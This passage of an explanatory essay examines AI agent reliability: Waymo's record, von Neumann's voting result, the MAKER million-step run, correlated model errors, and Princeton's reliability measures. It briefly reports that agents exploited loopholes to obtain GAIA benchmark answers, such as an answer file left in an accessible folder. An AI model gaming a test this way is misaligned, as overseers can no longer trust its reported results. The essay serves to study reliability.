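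The estimate depends on which curve is fitted. With a Weibull curve fitted to the same percentages, the 80% horizon triples, from three minutes to ten. METR's curve comes closer to the 15 minutes that Naam took from results on short tasks, which is a reason to prefer it here. OpenAI also warned that part of the improvement may reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Those choices could also hide progress, because the success rate can stay level if researchers give better agents harder work.

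Naam's critics mostly dispute what he infers about the pace of AI research, not his 15-minute figure. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, an essay on the blog that published Naam's September piece, cites two arguments against that inference. One is METR's estimate that AI accounts for most, perhaps 80%, of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the other, noting that in about three years models went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. He expects AI research to follow a similar course.

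Patel's example shows how fast a capability can appear, but it is weaker evidence about reliability. In mathematics one correct proof is enough, and a checker can discard any number of failed attempts. An agent that succeeds once in 1,000 tries is valuable for that work but useless for processing refunds. METR's estimate is also weaker evidence about reliability, because AI can speed up research a good deal while people catch its errors. OpenAI's agents failed to complete 14% of short tasks on their own, but they finished some of those with a person's help.

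### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for turning a system that works most of the time into one that almost never fails. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving software until 2022, told Patel in a 2025 interview that each further nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work. A demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time has only the first nine. Karpathy guessed that his team gained two or three nines in his five years at Tesla. He also recalled a faultless demonstration ride in one of Google's cars about a decade before the interview. Google started its project in 2009, but its successor, Waymo, did not open a driverless service to the general public until October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area.

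Driving software also improved more slowly than software agents have. METR found a 20-month doubling time for Tesla's system. At that pace, assuming a constant hazard rate, adding another nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes five and a half years. For software tasks, it takes less than two years, even with a doubling time of 196 days.

Waymo's cars eventually became safer than human drivers by most measures. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, compares the company's driverless trips up to January 2025 with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. Even 56.7 million miles are too few to compare deaths, because American traffic kills about one person every 80 million miles. If a death counts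 as a failure, American drivers have a success rate of nearly eight nines (99.999999%) per mile. A count of nines means little without a unit, because a 99% success rate would be disastrous per mile of driving but better than most employees manage per week of office work.

Waymo's record supports the engineering view because its cars' failure rate fell below that of human drivers while traffic remained ambiguous and unpredictable. The cars still make mistakes, but rarely enough for a city to let them drive. The record also supports those who expect unreliability to last a long time in practice. Google's project took eleven years to produce a public driverless service, which began in a small area that the company had mapped in detail.

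Neither lesson fully applies to agents. Waymo could spend those years on a single job whose rules hardly changed, whereas a company that sells a general agent has to make it dependable at thousands of jobs, many of which change every few months. But one improved model can raise success rates in all of those jobs at once. A car that can't handle a situation can also usually slow down, pull over and wait for help from a remote operator. An office agent can do much the same if it detects the problem before taking an action such as sending a payment.

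## Whether many unreliable agents can form a reliable system

Google and Waymo took eleven years to make self-driving cars dependable enough for the public. A company that wants dependable office work sooner could run several agents on the same task and act only on an answer that most of them give. Engineers have long built reliable machines from unreliable parts this way. Whether it works for agents depends largely on whether they make different mistakes.

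Adding agents can also make a system less reliable. If ten agents each do a different part of a job and every part has to be right, the job can fail up to ten times as often as a single part. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives this limit for agents whose errors nobody checks. It also cites measurements in which independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 relative to a single agent, and agents with a central coordinator by a factor of 4.4. These factors are averages over very different tasks, so they are only a rough guide. Coordination also takes time. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which compared 260 configurations on six benchmarks, "hybrid" multi-agent systems needed 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent.

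Voting uses the extra agents differently, by having all of them do the same part.

### Von Neumann's result

In lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how well a computer can work if each of its parts fails with probability ε at every operation, independently of the others. His basic idea was to feed the same input to three identical machines and pass on the majority output. If each machine is independently wrong with probability η, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. For η = 1%, that is about 0.03%.

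However, the part that takes the vote can fail too. With its errors included, the chance of a wrong output is

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

A long calculation goes through many such votes in a row. If ε is below one sixth, the chance of error settles slightly above ε. For example, parts that fail 8% of the time give a final error rate of roughly 10%, however long the calculation is. If ε is above one sixth, the output drifts toward being right half the time, which makes it useless. One sixth is the best case, though, and von Neumann's rigorous construction, which works for any circuit, needs ε below 0.73%.

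In this design the machine cannot be more reliable than the last part in the chain. Von Neumann avoided this limit by carrying every signal on a bundle of thousands of lines and reading the bundle as a "yes" if at least 93% of its lines were active. As long as each part's chance of failing is below about 1.07%, larger bundles can make the error rate arbitrarily low. He calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each failing once in 200 operations, could run for eight hours between errors if its builders multiplied everything 14,000 times. Raising that multiple by 25% would make the computer 1,600 times more reliable.

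Von Neumann considered this impractical with the technology of his day. The neuroscientist Warren McCulloch wrote in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was also unhappy with the result because it required better neurons than he could expect in real brains. Von Neumann called his own assumption of a constant, independent error rate unrealistic. He also warned that errors can grow instead of cancelling out when a circuit feeds its output back into its input, because the circuit may then preserve a mistake indefinitely. An agent that rereads its own earlier errors at every step has a similar problem.

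### A million steps without an error

Ordinary software can count agents' votes almost without error, which gives agents an advantage over vacuum tubes. Von Neumann's thresholds arose because the parts that counted the votes were themselves unreliable. With a reliable count, voting helps whenever a single answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with MAKER, a system built at the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments by other researchers, single models could usually solve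 the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more.

MAKER made separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for every move. Each call contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The calls left out the rest of the history, so the model could not imitate its earlier mistakes. The software discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, and kept asking until one answer had three more votes than any other. The position from the winning answer then went into the calls for the next move. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error.

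The chance that such a vote goes wrong is easy to work out. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same. This is the worst case, because wrong votes that are split between several answers are less likely to win. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by k, and swap the right and wrong votes. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer ahead by k. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones and the second has k more wrong votes than right ones, so the first is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. This holds for every such pair of sequences, so the odds of a correct decision are (p/(1 − p))^k to 1. The chance that a step fails is therefore at most

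1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

At p = 99% and k = 3, about one step in 970,000 fails. The table shows the effect over all 1,048,575 moves.

| Accuracy of one answer | Chance of a flawless run with a lead of 3 | Lead needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | almost 0% | 40 |
| 90% | almost 0% | 8 |
| 99% | 34% | 4 |
| 99.8% | 99% | 3 |

Increasing the lead by one vote multiplies the odds of choosing the correct answer by p/(1 − p), which is 99 when p is 99%. A task 99 times as long therefore needs a lead only one vote larger for the same chance of success. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99% accuracy, a lead of five votes gives a 90% chance of completing a billion steps without an error. An agent working alone without repairing its errors would need an error rate about 1,000 times lower to go from a million steps to a billion with the same chance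 of success.

Voting also needs few answers per step when most answers are right. At 99% accuracy and a required lead of three votes, a step takes slightly more than three answers on average. But this holds only if the steps are small. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, only about one call in 23,000 would get them all right, and the software would need an enormous number of calls to find matching answers.

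### What the puzzle supplied

Few real tasks suit this method as well as the Towers of Hanoi. The prompt gave the model a complete plan, which was to move the smallest disk to the next peg on every other move, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Each step was tiny and had only one right answer, so the software could count votes by matching answers exactly. The model needed no history beyond the position of the disks. The researchers also knew all the right answers, so they could measure the model's accuracy on sample steps and choose the required lead in votes before starting.

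Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle, but they chose it to test whether models could carry out a very long task without error. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) likewise describes MAKER as focusing on "flawless execution of a known plan", though it also suggests using millions of such agents in hospitals, factories and government. *LEAD* (2026) uses one step per call as a baseline on the Towers of Hanoi and a checkers puzzle, and it also gives the model the best strategy.

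Checking invoices against orders comes fairly close to these conditions. The company knows the procedure, each check is small, and the amounts either match or don't. But when the steps are known and each has a single right answer, ordinary software can often do the work. MAKER's method is most useful for steps that require a model to read ordinary language but leave little to its judgement, such as finding the payment date in a letter. It is much less suited to debugging a complex system, because nobody can list the steps in advance.

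For work of that kind, breaking the task into steps may be the hardest part. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution from insight, and say that insight may involve uncertainty that no amount of voting can remove. In a first attempt to extend the method, they had agents propose ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, vote on the proposals, and vote on how to combine the results. With enough votes, the system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and reached 95% on six-digit numbers.

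Exact matching can count votes on a multiplication problem because there is a single right answer. Two good plans for a software project may not have a sentence in common, so their votes can't be counted that way. Another model could judge which plans are equivalent, but it would make mistakes too, and the system would again have von Neumann's unreliable voter. A vote can also select a bad plan, and carrying it out without error wouldn't fix it.

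Voting can prevent irreversible errors, which a later repair can't, because the vote takes place before any action. Three agents could each work out whether Mei Davis saves more with the return or the exchange, and the harness could file only the winning option. Voting is less useful when an agent has to act to learn what the right action is. A company can't have three agents negotiate separately with the same supplier and then keep the best deal as if the other two conversations had never taken place. Software is easier, since agents can often try a change on a copy of the system first.

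### When voters make the same mistake

The voting formula assumes that answers are independent and equally likely to be right. Suppose instead that on one step in a million, every voter makes the same mistake. Requiring a larger lead, however large, would not prevent these mistakes, and a task of 1,048,575 steps would fail about 65% of the time. The chance of success would still fall exponentially with the number of steps, as in LeCun's argument, but the rate of shared mistakes would determine how fast.

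Meyerson and colleagues ran the same 10,000 steps twice to check for shared mistakes, and found no step that was wrong both times. Shared mistakes are therefore unlikely to affect more than about one step in 3,000, but the test provides almost no evidence about whether they affect one in a million. The flawless run is better evidence, although a system with a shared mistake on one step in a million would still complete the puzzle 35% of the time. Butler and Finelli describe a similar problem in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that when lives depend on software, the required reliability is so high that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

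MAKER's errors were not entirely independent. On one step that needed 18 votes, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one in both competing wrong answers and chose the same illegal move. The two answers differed only in how they wrote down the resulting position, which split the wrong votes. More generally, the first two answers were both wrong on more steps than chance would explain. Discarding malformed and overlong answers removed many of these cases, which Meyerson and colleagues consider more important than the small effect on average accuracy. They suggest rewording the prompt for each voter if shared errors remain.

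On harder questions, a model's most likely answer is often wrong, and more votes then make the result worse. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if some wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the chance of choosing the right answer falls to zero as the number of votes grows. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting hurt small models on most of the hard science problems in its test. Voting can also make models worse at checking other agents' work. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), where models verified mathematical solutions, voting lowered one model's score on altered problems from 76% to 32%. If a model consistently applies a wrong rule, more samples may only make its wrong judgment more stable.

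### Programs by different authors

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a vote decides between the outputs. Using separate teams is meant to avoid shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

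Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these shared faults. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody, or that testing removes individual slips and leaves common misconceptions. A program by one of the most experienced participants shared several faults with other programs.

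In these results, voting would still have helped, but much less than if the programs had failed independently. From the published counts, an average program failed 702 of the million tests. If three programs picked at random had voted, at least two of them would have failed together on about 37 tests, compared with about one if failures were independent. Voting would therefore have cut failures about 19-fold instead of more than 600-fold. Knight and Leveson say that N-version programming may still work, but less well than the theory predicts. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton that also found useful gains even though failures were not independent.

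The method never became common, partly because it multiplies the cost of writing software. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with it again because language models write programs cheaply. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that most research on such programs has measured whether they work and how much they differ, which doesn't show whether they fail independently.

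### Shared errors in language models

Measurements suggest that models share many errors, even when different companies built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not reliably identify which one.

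*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses a formula for how many independent votes a group of correlated votes is worth. If N voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and a million to only 3.3. The formula is a rough guide, because it assumes the same correlation for every question. *Model Capability Dominates* tested one remedy on competition mathematics, which was to give each voter a different method, such as working backwards or trying small cases first. It found that this did not help, while using a better model did.

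Combining models from different companies may not help much more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The article gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation for people. The gap between models and people may be smaller than it looks, because events that surprise every sensible forecaster create correlated errors even among forecasters with nothing else in common.

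As models improve, the errors they still make may overlap just as much as before, or more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Reasoning has a similar effect within one model. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 answers from the same models with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. Reasoning may remove random slips but leave misunderstandings in place, as testing may have done with the students' programs.

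A better model is still worth choosing, because one that makes a tenth as many errors will usually make fewer shared errors too, even if a larger share of its errors coincide. But voting then helps less, because the remaining errors are the ones it can't remove. The mathematics behind MAKER shows how to deal with random errors at low cost. Reducing shared errors requires information that the voters don't already have, such as a database lookup, a test run or a person who knows what the customer meant.

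Letting agents discuss their answers doesn't necessarily provide such information, and it can remove the independence they had, since copies may conform to one another. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) leaves debate between models out of its theory because the messages are "persuasive, and sometimes confidently wrong".

### Human organizations

Some human organizations have very few serious accidents even though everyone in them makes mistakes. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study what they called high-reliability organizations, including air traffic control and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. On a carrier, a young crew with high turnover launches and lands aircraft on a crowded deck. The researchers found that many people followed each landing from different positions and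 constantly checked one another over several channels. Even the lowest-ranking sailors on deck could stop flight operations if they saw a danger.

This kind of redundancy differs from a vote among identical agents. The people on deck have different jobs and see different things, so one may easily spot a mistake that another can't see. They also act on warnings, which agents seldom did in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced. Agents could copy both practices. For instance, one agent could read only the customer's request and another only the database, with either able to halt a refund. Most tests of voting give every agent the same question and information, so they don't show how well this would work.

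The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less hopeful. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, so several small failures can combine into something the operators don't understand. The systems are also tightly coupled, which means one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow called such accidents normal, even if they are rare, because they follow from the system's design.

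He also thought that redundancy could make matters worse by adding parts that interact. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal added as a safety measure came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused a partial meltdown. Scott Sagan compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, and concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's view better. None of those near-accidents caused a nuclear explosion, which shows how rare the worst outcome can be even under Perrow's conditions.

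MAKER is tightly coupled, since one wrong move spoils every later one, but its parts interact in only one simple way, so Perrow's argument doesn't predict that it will fail. A company whose agents edit the same files, message one another and react to each other's changes within seconds would meet both of his conditions. The company could loosen the coupling with delays, spending limits and actions people can undo, but it would lose some of the agents' speed, which is often a main reason for using them.

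## Whether more capable models behave more consistently

How much an agent's behaviour varies between runs, and why, affects both how much voting can help and how far an employer can trust an agent that succeeded yesterday. Developers can eliminate some of this variation, but have had less success reducing the rest.

### Why two runs of the same task differ

Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software draws each token partly by chance. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much. If the model gives a token the probability p, the software draws it with a probability proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose a model is choosing what to file for Mei Davis, the customer in τ-bench, and gives "return" a probability of 60% and "exchange" 40%. The software picks "return" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 69% of the time at 0.5, and every time at 0.

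Even at temperature zero, runs can differ. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A server handles requests from many users together, and the number of requests at any moment can change the order in which its chips add. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. The two runs then have different contexts and can produce very different outputs.

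Developers can also remove the variation caused by rounding on the server. If the chips always add in the same order, however busy the server is, the same prompt gives the same text. *Defeating nondeterminism in LLM inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), which Rabanser and colleagues cite, addresses this problem. A fixed order can be somewhat slower, because the fastest order depends on how many requests the server is handling. Random token selection and rounding on the server are therefore not permanent sources of unreliability. Providers leave them in because randomness is often useful and speed saves money.

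A third source of inconsistency remains even when the other two are gone. A deterministic agent always responds the same way to identical text, but "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" are different texts, and determinism doesn't guarantee that the agent will treat them alike. In practice, an agent hardly ever sees exactly the same context twice, because the date changes, a web page is updated or a customer adds a remark.

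Removing randomness doesn't remove errors either. The erratic agent from earlier has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. If its developer makes the software use the same "random" numbers every time, the agent will solve the same 80 or so tasks on every run, so it will look like the steady agent. But if someone rewords all the requests, it may well solve a different 80. Its results now vary with small changes in the input instead of between repeated runs, and a company is less likely to notice this in testing.

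### Fifteen agents and twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made the most thorough measurements of these differences, and presented the final version of their study at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested agents built on 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, which require searching the web, working with files and doing calculations, and 26 airline cases from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline cases because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys.

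Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but users can't change it on reasoning models. They also reworded the requests, made tools fail and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They calculated twelve measures from the results, in four groups.

| Group | What the measures cover |
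|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; same kinds of actions; same order of actions; similar use of time and money |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail; when data formats change; when the request is reworded |
| Predictability | Confidence matching the success rate; higher confidence for successes than for failures; a score combining both |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rules; severity of the violations |

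Over the 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, the average of the first three groups. Reliability improved moderately on the airline cases and hardly at all on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a good average. The newest models broke fewer rules in the airline cases. Their most common violation was getting an amount wrong, such as a charge or refund.

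Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers built the reliability average. Most agents, including some of the weakest, already score close to 1 when tools fail or data formats change. These scores can't rise much further, which limits how much the average rises when an agent improves on other measures. The individual measures are therefore more informative than the average.

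### The corrected consistency score

If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its outcome-consistency score for that task is

(2p − 1)².

A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, 0.36 if the results split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The agent's overall score is the average over tasks.

The preprint used a different formula, which contained a mistake. It divided an estimate of the spread between runs by the largest spread possible at that success rate, and subtracted the result from 1. With five runs, the estimate for any task with mixed results was always 25% larger than that maximum, so the task got a score of −0.25, which the program replaced with zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded three times. In effect, the preprint reported the share of tasks on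 which all five runs ended the same way, so its consistency scores were too low and aren't comparable with the new ones.

Four readers pointed out the mistake. For the final version, Princeton also closed several loopholes that let agents find the answers to GAIA. One was a file containing the correct answer in a folder the agent could open, and another was public copies of the test on the web. These changes are another reason not to compare old and new results.

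If an agent solves a task with probability p, the chance that two runs end differently is 2p(1 − p). The consistency score, (2p − 1)², equals one minus twice that chance. Estimating the score from five runs makes an agent look slightly too consistent, because the runs sometimes agree by luck. A task that the agent solves exactly half the time should score zero, but averages 0.2. Multiplying the estimated chance of disagreement by 5/4 corrects for this.

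The table averages the tracker's corrected scores for the four most accurate agents and for the other eleven.

| | Four most accurate agents | Other eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 47% |
| Same outcome | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Same order of actions | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Confidence matching success rate | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Higher confidence for successes | 0.65 | 0.63 |

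By this comparison, more accurate agents repeat their outcomes more often. Two runs of the same task end differently about 10% of the time for the top four and about 19% for the rest. Rabanser and colleagues still describe outcome consistency as low, and it is low for unattended work. But their statement that consistency has improved little is more accurate for the order of actions than for outcomes.

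Some of the gain in outcome consistency follows from higher accuracy. An agent with 50% accuracy can have any consistency score from 0 to 1, depending on whether it fails at random or always on the same tasks. With 80% accuracy the score can't be below 0.36, and with 99% it can't be below 0.96, because there are too few failures to make the results vary much. A very weak agent can also be consistent. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 17% of the time but scores 0.80, mostly because it repeatedly fails the same tasks.

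This may help explain another finding that remains in the final version. Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a problem. That is plausible, since agents tend to choose similar kinds of actions each time but in a different order. A varying order makes an agent's work harder to audit, but does no harm if every order leads to the right result.

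The correction doesn't affect the findings on confidence and rewording, because those measures don't use the consistency formula.

### Recognizing failures and handling rewordings

An agent's confidence can be useful in two ways. The agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports more confidence on tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which tasks it got wrong.

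Calibration has improved noticeably. The top four score 0.85, meaning their stated confidence was off by 15 percentage points on average, compared with 34 points for the others. Discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, has hardly changed. The top four average 0.65, while guessing would give 0.5. The most accurate agent scores 0.54, so its confidence would be almost useless to an employer deciding which results to check.

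Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination generally improved on the airline cases but stagnated on GAIA, and got worse in some of the newest models. They suggest that success is easier to predict in the airline cases because the agent has few possible actions there and the simulated customer reacts to what it does. Even in those cases, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could raise their accuracy somewhat by setting aside the cases they were least sure of. Such differences between models are uncertain because there were only 26 airline tasks.

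To test sensitivity to wording, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each request in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. One version of a GAIA-style question reads "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". The score is accuracy on the new versions divided by accuracy on the original, capped at 1. With a score of 0.87, the top four agents' accuracy would fall from 78% to about 68%.

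Most of the leading models handled rewording well in the airline cases, but several did much worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues offer a sensible explanation. An airline agent can take only a few actions, so a slight misreading usually leads to the same booking or refund. On the open web, the same misreading can send an agent to different pages, and each later step builds on what it found there.

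The score has two weaknesses. It may understate an agent's consistency, because GPT-4o may have changed the meaning of some requests while rewording them, which could justify a different answer. It can also overstate consistency, because it compares only averages. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, its score is still a perfect 1. Anyone relying on an agent to handle the same request in different words needs to know how many individual results change.

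### Whether higher accuracy would be enough

One objection to measuring reliability separately from accuracy is that reliability will improve on its own as agents become more accurate. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true at perfect accuracy but consider it irrelevant to current agents, which are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They also expect researchers to keep making tests harder as models improve, so agents will continue to fail some of them.

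But the objection becomes stronger well before accuracy reaches 100%. At 99% accuracy, outcomes are necessarily consistent, so what matters is how severe and how predictable the remaining failures are. In an article about the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues consider whether a company could then tolerate completely unpredictable errors. They think that doing so in high-stakes work without supervision would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they don't think agents built on language models are on track to reach that.

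The gap is certainly large on their own tests, though that isn't evidence that progress will stop. The most accurate agent fails one task in five, so it would need 200 times fewer failures to reach three nines (99.9% success) and 20,000 times fewer to reach five (99.999%). The tests are also too small to confirm that an agent had reached either level. Five runs of 191 tasks make 955 attempts, and even if they were independent, 955 successes would show only that the failure rate was probably below 0.3%.

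The researchers acknowledge that their forecast is uncertain. They calculated from the preprint's results that agents would be perfectly reliable in three years if reliability kept rising in a straight line. They rejected that projection because they expect each further nine of reliability (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) to be about as hard to gain as the last. The starting figures have also changed since then, so the three-year figure shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

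The researchers expect unreliability to limit the use of agents unless developers work on reliability separately from accuracy. They take improvements in calibration and safety as a sign that companies trained for them, but they can't confirm this because the companies don't publish their methods. Consistency and discrimination may be harder to improve, or developers may not have tried very hard yet. If lack of effort is the main reason, both could improve quickly once companies train for them.

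Rabanser and colleagues warn that training a model to act consistently may conflict with the exploration it needs to discover new strategies. They suggest letting agents try different approaches during development and follow one settled plan once deployed. That could work for refunds, where the same procedure fits most cases. It is harder to apply to research or debugging, where the agent often has to work out the procedure as it goes.

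### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied a related question: when a model fails, does it fail in the same way each time? They used a standard method from statistics that splits error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many runs, such as a constant preference for one wrong answer. Variance is the error that comes from differences between runs. The researchers use "error-incoherence" to mean variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes follow no pattern.

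For a task that an agent passes with probability p, measured as squared distance from a pass, this becomes

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p).

Dividing the last term by the total gives p, so for a single task the share of error due to variance equals the success rate.

| Success rate | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
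| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

An agent can therefore fail much less often, and vary much less between runs, even as variance accounts for a growing share of its error. Princeton's scores show a similar pattern. With the correction for five runs, variance makes up about 23% of the total error for the four most accurate agents and 18% for the others. But the top four have less than half as much total error as the others and only about half as much variance.

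Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models, all current in the summer of 2025. The tests included science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about the models' attitudes to safety. The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question. On the science and general-knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance they measured there includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as random sampling of tokens.

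The clearest result was that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so difficulty alone could explain this. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer one.

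This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes random errors. A model may already be confused, and that confusion could cause both the unusually long reasoning and the varied answers. When models had a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. That fits Althoubi's finding that models' wrong answers were more alike with reasoning switched on. Allowing more reasoning therefore seems to help a little, even though an unusually long run is a warning sign.

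The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. The variance share fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. The fall on easy questions may mean that the few remaining errors came mostly from questions the models always got wrong.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models came closer to the target, and their bias fell faster than their variance. They seemed to learn where to go before they learned to get there reliably. This simple experiment is weak evidence about large models, but it shows how random errors can come to make up most of the total error even as all errors shrink.

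### What the variance share says about future failures

Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of much more capable AI on difficult tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal that nobody intended. In their example, an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Critics objected first to the word "incoherence". In ordinary use, an incoherent agent can't stick to a plan, but the measure only describes how a model's errors are divided between bias and variance. One critic imagined a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. It would count as almost completely incoherent by this measure, yet it would hardly ever fail. Randomness can also be the best policy, as in poker, where a player who always bluffs in the same situations is easy to beat. One of the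 researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion, and the team revised its summary to make clear that the measure is separate from the overall error rate.

Critics also thought the original summary overstated the effect of model size, since the variance share stayed level or fell with size in most of the language model experiments. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's researchers at Anthropic, replied that the answer depends on how much weight each experiment gets. In his view, greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors less random, but the link between longer tasks and more random errors is very robust. That is a fair reading of the results, and it is a more modest claim than saying larger models become more erratic.

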